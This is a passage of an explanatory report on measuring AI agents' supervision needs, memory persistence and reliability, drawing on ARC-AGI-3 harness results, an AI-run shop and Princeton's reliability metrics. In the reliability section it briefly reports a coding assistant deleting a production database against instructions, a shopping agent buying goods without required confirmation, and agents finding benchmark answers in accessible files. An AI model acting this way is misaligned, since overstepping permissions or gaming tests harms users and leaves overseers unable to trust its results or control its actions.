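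Review time can become the main limit as agents improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more code. If a program takes a person six hours to write and two to review, a model that writes it instantly still leaves two hours of human work. Measuring supervision by counting interruptions during the writing would miss those two hours.

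Minutes of review can understate how much supervision a system needs, because careless people spend less time reviewing. A business owner who approves bookkeeping entries without reading them would report very little supervision and might discover the mistakes only at the end of the tax year. Any measure of supervision should therefore be reported with a success rate and a record of errors that people found later.

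Recording why someone stepped in also helps. Of the three interventions in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, only the request for a clearer paper corrected the agents' own work. For the strong accounting product, the record would list nearly all of the 1,000 approvals as required by the owner's settings and about 10 as corrections. It would list no interventions for the weak product, despite its 300 wrong entries.

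## Persistence: how long a system keeps its context and goals

Someone who checks an agent's work every hour can remind it of its task, but an agent that works alone for weeks has to keep track of its goal, its instructions and what it has already done.

### Three kinds of persistence

Persistence within a session is the ability to keep track of one piece of work from start to finish. An accounting system that has it still follows the owner's opening instructions when it reaches the 300th invoice. Persistence across sessions is the ability to use information from earlier, separate work. For example, the system can apply January's decision about laptops when more arrive in June. Lasting learning changes how well the system performs later. If the owner corrects 50 foreign-currency invoices, a system that has learned from them makes fewer mistakes on the next 50, even on invoices unlike any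 the owner corrected.

Within a session, a language model can use only what is in its context window and what training has stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. When a session outgrows the window, the harness has to delete the oldest material or condense it.

A new session starts with an empty context window, so the harness has to save notes or records from earlier sessions and load the relevant ones into the new session. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys several systems that do this, including MemGPT and MemoryBank, and reports that they substantially improve retention and retrieval but that memory remains "largely external to the model". Such a system can still lose information if it doesn't save it or doesn't retrieve it when needed.

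The most direct way to make learning last is to change the model's weights. Developers normally freeze these when training ends, so after a year of keeping a company's accounts, a model has the same weights as on its first day. Further training could change them, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones. Notes can also produce some lasting learning without changing the weights. For example, a note explaining which exchange rate to use would improve later invoices. Notes are probably worse at capturing skills that are hard to put into words.

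Remembering a goal doesn't guarantee that a system will keep pursuing it. Akinrele and colleagues list goal drift among the recurring problems of long-running systems, and say that most current systems don't maintain stable goals from one interaction to the next. A system also has to know when to stop using a memory. If the owner changes the laptop rule in April, the system should no longer be applying the January rule in June. The Belief-R benchmark tests whether models revise their conclusions when they get new information, and many models failed to do so reliably. Models that revised more readily were often worse at keeping conclusions that still held.

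### Memory within a session: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with several levels each. The agent gets no instructions and is never told the objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The benchmark tests exploration, modeling (working out the rules), goal-setting, and planning and execution. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had named memory among the new abilities the benchmark would require, but memory is not on this list. It still matters, because an agent that forgets the rules it discovered on the first level has to rediscover them on later levels.

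ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalizes forgetting when it leads to extra actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1, and later levels count for more. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model's input included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

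OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. OpenAI was testing its own model. It doesn't report a separate score for each change, so we can't tell which one helped more.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves during a game. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Results for four of the settings are below.

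| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% less text. This suggests that in the Standard harness, Astra spent much of its effort repeating work it had already done.

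Astra's Standard score was oddly higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but perhaps a model that reasons less in private loses less when the harness discards that reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 tests more than memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims that perception, not planning, governs performance on it, and that the scoring favors systems whose software analyzes the grid and plans ahead over those that learn by trial and error. A low score could therefore mean that a model misread the grid rather than forgot the rules. Poor perception is less likely to explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because the same model played the same games in both harnesses.

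Even a score of 99.9% shows persistence only within a session. In the Standard harness, Astra invented a compact shorthand to record object positions, the rules and its plans, but the harness carried those notes forward only within one game. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, objects that Astra's notation was discarded after use and could not accumulate across tasks. The same limit applies to a newer result, the 100% that Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported in December for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter.

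A model's memory within a session can also depend on the type of material. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott judged that models could already retain text at least as well as people. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, which was higher than the older GPT-4o's 38.8% but still below the human average. Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

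### Whether the harness's memory counts as the system's own

Khoja and Hiscott, like Hendrycks and colleagues, regard a long context window as a workaround that is impractical over weeks or months. They say the model still has "a kind of 'amnesia'" at the start of each session, and they think a real solution may require lasting changes to its weights. Khoja had co-written the definition of AGI under which GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Of all the abilities GPT-5 lacked, he and Hiscott consider this the only one that needed a breakthrough rather than ordinary engineering.

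Another objection is that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar game. If engineers have decided in advance what an agent should record about a game, they deserve much of the credit for its memory. The same caution applies to entries in ARC Prize's competition, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as purpose-built. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. This is higher than Astra's Standard score, but Tufa Labs used a system designed for the contest and was tested on a different set of games.

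The case for counting the harness is that people use the whole product. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and that ChatGPT and Codex use both. A test without them measures a system that few customers use. People rely on outside memory too, and a bookkeeper who looks up January's decision in a file doesn't necessarily have a bad memory. A person would also struggle with ARC-AGI-3 if they forgot the reasoning behind every move.

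Chollet has proposed a compromise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less fair, and wants testers to report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, though it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

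Chollet's rule seems right for judging a product, but it doesn't address Khoja and Hiscott's claim that such memory stops working over weeks or months. Researchers can check that claim only by testing systems after long delays.

### Retention curves and half-life

Przemyslaw Chojecki's retention curve, from *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, is meant for such tests:

q(t) = q₀ · e^(−λt)

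As before, q₀ is the initial quality, t is the delay in days, λ is the rate of forgetting, and the half-life is ln 2/λ.

Suppose an accounting system correctly answers 90% of questions about the owner's decisions on the day the owner makes them (q₀ = 0.9), and λ = 0.05 a day. Its half-life is 0.693/0.05, or about 14 days. It answers 63% correctly after a week and 0.9 × e^(−1.5), or about 20%, after 30 days. A company that closes its accounts once a month would have to explain most of its decisions again each time.

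The ten-axis scale combines forgetting with retrieval:

M = ½ · (e^(−λ/λ_max) + R)

R is the share of recorded facts that the system finds when it searches for them. λ_max is the fastest rate of forgetting that testers will tolerate, which they can set by choosing a minimum half-life. If they choose 30 days, the system above scores 0.11 for retention. If it finds 90% of the recorded facts, its memory score is (0.11 + 0.9)/2, or about 0.51. Testers then rescale this number against reference systems.

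The scale requires a final score of at least 0.5 for "self-improving AI", 0.7 for what Chojecki calls "baby AGI" and 0.85 for full AGI. "Baby AGI" must also keep its memory of a project for at least 30 days. If the rescaling left scores unchanged, a system with perfect retrieval would pass the 0.5 threshold even if it retained nothing else. To reach 0.85, the same system would need a half-life nearly three times the minimum. Memory in the harness can therefore add substantially to a system's score, but it isn't enough on its own for the highest level.

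An exponential curve describes gradual forgetting, but AI systems may not lose information that way. A saved file is as good after a year as after a day, unless someone deletes it or the system stops finding it. When the harness drops material from the context window, that material is gone at once. A system that remembered everything for 20 days and then lost it all would have a half-life of 20 days, but a smooth curve fitted to its results would wrongly show a decline in the first week. Chojecki also allows testers to read the half-life directly from the results, which is safer. The paper illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so it doesn't establish the half-life of any real product.

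### The homeostatic account of general intelligence

Brett Reynolds takes the argument about delays further in *From Checklists to Clusters* (October 2025). He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of science. A standard example is a biological species, whose members share many traits because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is likewise a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that maintain them. A system that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow has some of the abilities but lacks the mechanisms to maintain them.

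He proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability:** Testers measure the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' list, then repeat the tests after a delay, without some of the system's tools, or with the questions reworded. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the index is (1 + r)/2, with r averaged over the different disturbances.
- **Durable learning:** Testers teach the system something new, then test it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days, with no tools and nothing carried over. The index is the average share of the original score that it keeps. A system that scores 80% at first, then 60%, 40% and 20%, keeps 75%, 50% and 25%, so its index is 0.5.
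- **Error decay:** The system makes several attempts at a hard task, with a little feedback after each. The index is the overall reduction in errors, lowered if errors rise along the way. If the error rate goes from 80% to 40%, back up to 60% and then down to 20%, the overall reduction is 75%. Since 20 of the 100 points of movement were in the wrong direction, the index is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Durable learning is the closest of these to what this report calls persistence. Profile stability is harder to interpret. If every score fell by half, the correlation r would still be 1, so Reynolds also reports how far the average score falls. If the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, r would be 0, but the index would still be 0.5.

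Reynolds also wants to replace Hendrycks and colleagues' equal weights. His example gives 14% to reasoning; 13% each to knowledge and mathematics; 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing; 8% each to visual and auditory processing; 7% each to memory storage and memory retrieval; and 6% to speed. He bases the weights mostly on how closely each ability is associated with general intelligence in people, and partly on whether other abilities depend on it. He calls the percentages illustrative and asks testers to report how the total changes under other reasonable choices.

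Reynolds says that a system unable to retain anything new lacks something essential to intelligence, yet he reduces the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%. With his weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%, although the model still scores zero for storage. The weighted total understates this weakness, so the durable learning index would have to show it.

Reynolds's most useful proposal may be his test for whether an outside aid extends an ability or hides its absence. Testers run the system with all its aids, then with weakened ones, then with none. In his invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% and then 65%, so its database was adding to an ability it already had. Another's falls from 80% to 45% and then 20%, so most of its score depended on the aid. He treats a drop of more than 30 points when the aids are weakened as a sign that they were hiding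 the lack of an ability.

By that rule, Astra's 36-point drop between harnesses at maximum effort would count against it, which seems too harsh. The Standard harness removes the model's own reasoning, which is different from removing a database, and Astra still scored 62.7% with only its notes. Reynolds also designed the rule for a full set of ability tests, not a single benchmark.

He makes four predictions:

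1. Models with poor durable learning will lose more of their reasoning ability after a three-day delay than models with good durable learning.
2. Improving durable learning will help planning and the use of tools more than it helps speed or answers to one-off factual questions.
3. Turning off document search will cost stable systems less than 10 points on retrieval and unstable systems more than 30.
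4. When two systems have equal test scores, the more stable one will do better in real use within six months.

Reynolds reports no tests of these predictions, and all the scores and thresholds in the paper are illustrative. There is already some reason to doubt the prediction about reasoning. A model with frozen weights retains nothing from a session three days ago, but it should solve new logic problems of the same kind about as well as before, because nothing in it has changed. Reynolds says that if models with poor durable learning keep their reasoning ability as well as other models do, his account is wrong about how the two are related. The prediction is more plausible for reasoning that builds on earlier work, as in the third week of a research project.

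### A shop run by an AI agent

Running a business requires all three kinds of persistence. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave in the real world, has had AI agents run businesses with real money. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

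One of these is Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves. The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease and gave Luna its instructions. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Backlund says they want to understand how AI models behave in situations the founders expect to become common.

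In its first two weeks, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports early revenue of only $2,000 and quotes Backlund's view that Luna could do each necessary task individually but might lack "a strategic element".

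Huxiu reports that an AI-run shop in San Francisco, presumably Andon Market, lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on rent and approved staff leave too freely. It gives no source for the figure, which should be checked against Andon Labs' accounts. Even a confirmed loss would not show that the AI managed the shop badly, because many new shops lose money early on and there was no similar human-run shop for comparison.

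It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from poor persistence. Luna might have ordered too much because it lost track of what was in stock, or because it remembered the stock correctly but misjudged demand. It might have made scheduling mistakes because it forgot when employees were available, or because it never asked them. Luna's logs could distinguish between these explanations by showing what information it had at each decision and whether it repeated mistakes after someone had corrected them.

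## Reliability: how far a system can be trusted when errors are costly

Mistakes by AI agents can do far more harm than an unnecessary order of stock. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes several failures. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required. A New York City chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

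Internal assessments had rated all three systems reasonably capable. A success rate shows how often a system fails, but not whether it fails on the same tasks each time, whether it gives any warning, or how much damage the failures cause.

### The four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability. They found the same four concerns in each and turned them into 12 metrics.

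| Part | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system get the same result when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
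| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Share of tasks with no rule broken, severity of violations |

"Safety" here covers only the harm an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task, not harm from deliberate attacks or from agents with goals of their own.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet suit AI agents, because nobody can list the conditions an agent will meet, and people may not agree on what counts as a failure. For example, an airline's agent might change the right booking but skip the identity check, which is a success by one standard and a failure by another.

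To measure consistency, they run each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of the runs, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give 0.36. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The outcome consistency range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, predates the correction.

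An agent can also be consistent by always failing, so consistency is of little use without accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker gets 16.7% of tasks right, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten others.

The order in which an agent acts can matter even when the outcome doesn't change. An agent that sometimes checks the stock before charging a customer's card and sometimes after may complete every sale. But if it is interrupted after charging the card and before checking the stock, the customer may have paid for goods the shop doesn't have. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order in which they took them.

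Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that normally solves 80% of tasks, but only 60% after someone rewords the instructions, scores 0.75. On the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 when tools fail, but only two do when the instructions are reworded. Customers word the same request differently, so a company can't treat this as rare. Rewording hurt accuracy more on open-ended research questions than in customer service, probably because an agent that misreads a research question can go wrong in many more ways.

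### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The most common measure of success is pass@1, the probability that a system succeeds on a single attempt at a task. The stricter pass^k is the probability that it succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. It is easily confused with pass@k, which is much more lenient because it requires only one success in k attempts.

If every attempt is independent and has the same probability of success p, then:

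- pass^k = p^k
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a system that succeeds 90% of the time, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while pass@8 is almost exactly 100%.

Real tasks are not all equally hard, so pass^k can be much higher than this formula gives. Suppose one system always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 10, while another has a 90% chance of success on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but pass^8 is 90% for the first and 43% for the second. Only the first system's failures are predictable enough to plan around, as with the foreign-currency invoices in the accounting example.

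*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and it succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only about 2% of the time.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has results for much newer models. It ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times.

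| Model | At least one success in 20 | All 20 successful (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi-K3 could do nearly every task some of the time, but fewer than a fifth of them reliably. The estimates in the last column are slightly too high because they raise the success rate on each task to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still counts for 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. GPT-5.2 actually succeeded all 20 times on 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

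Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were far more consistent, with the highest pass^20 scores at 47.5% and 46.9%. Astra ranked only fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it regularly failed.

The model that can solve the most tasks isn't always the most consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested models on programming in unfamiliar codebases, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra earned full credit on all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. A programmer who can run the agent several times and test the results would do better with Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

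Models with nearly equal average scores can also differ in how consistently they succeed. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 90% of single attempts in a newer version of τ-bench, and a smaller model trained for such work succeeded on 89%. When all three attempts at a task had to succeed, the scores fell to 82% and 78%.

Measurements of an agent's consistency can vary between rounds of testing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that of 24 tasks with at least one success in five runs, only 12 had five successes. But when the same agent, built on Anthropic's Sonnet, went through two rounds of testing, its results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of a 50-task subset in the other. A random subset would normally have come much closer to 25%.

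Repeating a task doesn't help if a system makes the same mistake every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of these tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* reports that the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. A user who ran such an agent three times and trusted the majority answer would mostly get the same wrong answer and be more confident in it.

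### Knowing when it is likely to be wrong

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is its ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Testers measure this by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

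These are different abilities. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score rewards both. In the Princeton version, it is

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one given with 60% confidence loses 0.36.

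Calibration has improved a lot. Scores on Princeton's tracker range from 0.36 for the worst agent to 0.93 for the best, and Rabanser and colleagues say newer models generally do better. Discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which gets 80.0% of tasks right, scores 0.54, so its confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures barely better than chance.

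The Princeton team asked agents how confident they were after each task. A warning would be more useful earlier, when a person could still step in, but *Last Step Matters* (2026) found early confidence to be a poor guide on long tasks. Halfway through, the agents' confidence averaged 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, still far too high.

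Training may help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small model by rewarding it for confidence that matched the eventual result. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, the model learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them. It did not learn to tell which attempts would fail on tasks it sometimes completed. An agent like this could pass its hardest tasks to a person, but it would give little warning of an occasional failure on a familiar one.

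A confident wrong answer can have legal consequences. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey, so he bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the chatbot had given no sign of uncertainty and had no way to refer the question to a more authoritative source.

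### What an error costs

Whether a system is reliable enough depends on how much its errors cost and who catches them. Take two systems with invented numbers. The first is right 99% of the time, but each error is silent and costs $100,000. The second is right only 90% of the time, but it flags every error, and a person then spends $50 correcting the result. The average losses per task are:

- **First system:** 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000
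- **Second system:** 0.10 × $50 = $5

The second system makes ten times as many errors and costs 200 times less.

False alarms wouldn't change this much. If the second system also flagged a fifth of its correct answers, a person would check 28% of all tasks, and the average cost would rise to $14. Missed errors matter far more. If the system fails to flag a share m of its errors, and each of those costs $100,000, the average loss is

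0.10 × (1 − m) × $50 + 0.10 × m × $100,000

which is roughly $5 + $10,000m. The two systems cost the same when m is about 10%. The second system therefore has to catch at least nine in ten of its own errors to be the better choice. With discrimination scores as low as those on the tracker, most agents would probably have to flag a large share of their correct work to do that.

The Princeton safety score also combines how often things go wrong with how badly:

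1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

GPT-4o reads a record of what the agent did and grades each violation as minor, medium or severe. The researchers weight these grades at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One of the most accurate agents on the tracker breaks a rule on 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scores 0.97 for safety.

That number looks more reassuring than it should because a deleted database counts as only four times as bad as a misnamed folder, whereas in the example above a silent error costs 2,000 times as much as a flagged one. An organization would do better to use its own costs in the calculation. Rabanser and colleagues partly address the problem by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a few severe failures. They found that violations were much less common in the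 newest models and that severe ones were rare. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning over several steps. They used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 that contained errors. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of dates and data.

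They conclude that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.79 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.89 on the other.

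Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is scored. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, much more widely than consistency, which ranges from 0.69 to 0.84. "Small improvements" therefore fairly describes consistency, but not every part of reliability.

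Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can approach a task in more ways and so varies more from run to run.

The study is also limited because it used only one harness for each benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks. While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or in copies online. The team closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

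*One Success Isn't Reliability* gives some reason to think that consistency is now improving much faster than accuracy in the newest models. On its benchmark, success on single attempts rose by 12 percentage points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, from 46.3% to 58.3%, while the estimated chance of 20 successes in a row rose by 35 points, from 11.8% to 46.9%. The benchmark covers only one kind of work, and the comparison involves only one developer's models, but the Princeton study included no model as new as Astra.

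Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability, because today's agents make far too many errors for one to guarantee the other. They accept that a system that was never wrong would also be reliable. In an article about their study, they estimate that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable errors stopped mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work. They don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

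They also acknowledge that they could be wrong, because reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They expect progress to slow instead, with the step from 99% to 99.9% about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That seems a reasonable guess, but they don't test it.

### Repeated runs on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues asked how reliability changes as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from five minutes or less to two hours or more. Each model tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 attempts.

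Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person nearly an hour may need only four to eight actions from an agent.

The ranking of the models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air was best on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, but fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but Llama was 20 points ahead on the longest. A company that used a short test to choose between them could easily pick the one that is less reliable on long tasks.

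These results are useful, but they reveal less about reliability than the title *Beyond pass@1* suggests. Khanal and colleagues define pass^k and ran every task three times, but their main results are pass@1 scores. These scores show that longer tasks are harder, not that results on them are more erratic. Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. By the rule they use, this is true of only two of the ten models on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours.

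Two of the new metrics are less informative than they seem. The first, the "variance amplification factor", divides the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the factor mostly restates how success rates changed. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, which gives variances of 0.198 and 0.250 and a ratio of 1.26, the same figure the paper reports. Khanal and colleagues present the higher factors of stronger models as a surprising discovery, but a model that falls from 94% to 83% will always have a higher factor than one that falls from 18% to 5%.

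The second metric is meant to detect a "meltdown", in which an agent stops making sensible progress. At the paper's threshold, it is triggered only if the agent used at least four different tools in its last five actions. A good programmer might well trigger it by listing the files, reading one, editing it and running the tests. It would also miss an agent stuck in a loop with a single tool. Two of the best models "melted down" most often, on 19% and 13% of the longest tasks, but these rates may reflect ordinary work as much as confusion.

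One of the two harnesses let agents save notes, which they saw at every step. Saving notes did not clearly help any model on the longer tasks, and it made six worse by Khanal and colleagues' count. Each attempt ran in a single session, where the agent could already see its earlier steps, so the notes took up space without adding much. We can't tell from this result whether notes help when work continues in a new session.

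### How much testing a rare error needs

A severe error that happens once in a thousand tasks will usually not appear in a test of a few hundred. The formula used earlier for a system that beats every specialist in a sample applies here too: with a true error rate of p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

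p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, testers can be confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. With one failure, they would need roughly 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

| Claim about the error rate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

The last row corresponds to aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly an aircraft for three billion hours before approving it, so engineers also analyze how each part can fail and require critical software to behave the same way every time. Such analysis is much harder for a language model, which can respond differently to identical requests.

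Current agent benchmarks are far too small to give a good estimate of how often rare, severe failures occur. Five runs of Princeton's 26 customer-service tasks make 130 trials. An agent with no severe failures in those trials could still have a true severe-failure rate above 2%. Repeated runs of the same task also aren't fully independent. If the 26 tasks were the only independent evidence, the rate could be as high as 11%.

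The trials also have to resemble the work the system will do. A clean record on 3,000 simple refunds provides no such assurance about disputed ones. Records from real use can cover many more cases, since a service that handles 100,000 requests a month would reach 300,000 in three months. But these records only help if somebody notices the errors, and the expensive errors in the earlier example were silent.

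### Human error and human checking

People make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a system that replaces them. A fair comparison needs a human baseline and should weight errors on both sides by how much harm they cause. The results above mostly compare AI agents with each other, so they don't show whether a person would have been more consistent.

Even if an AI system made errors at the same rate as human bookkeepers, the risks would differ. Bookkeepers make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand companies that use the same system may all get the same tax rule wrong in the same month. But a single fix could then correct the error at all of them.

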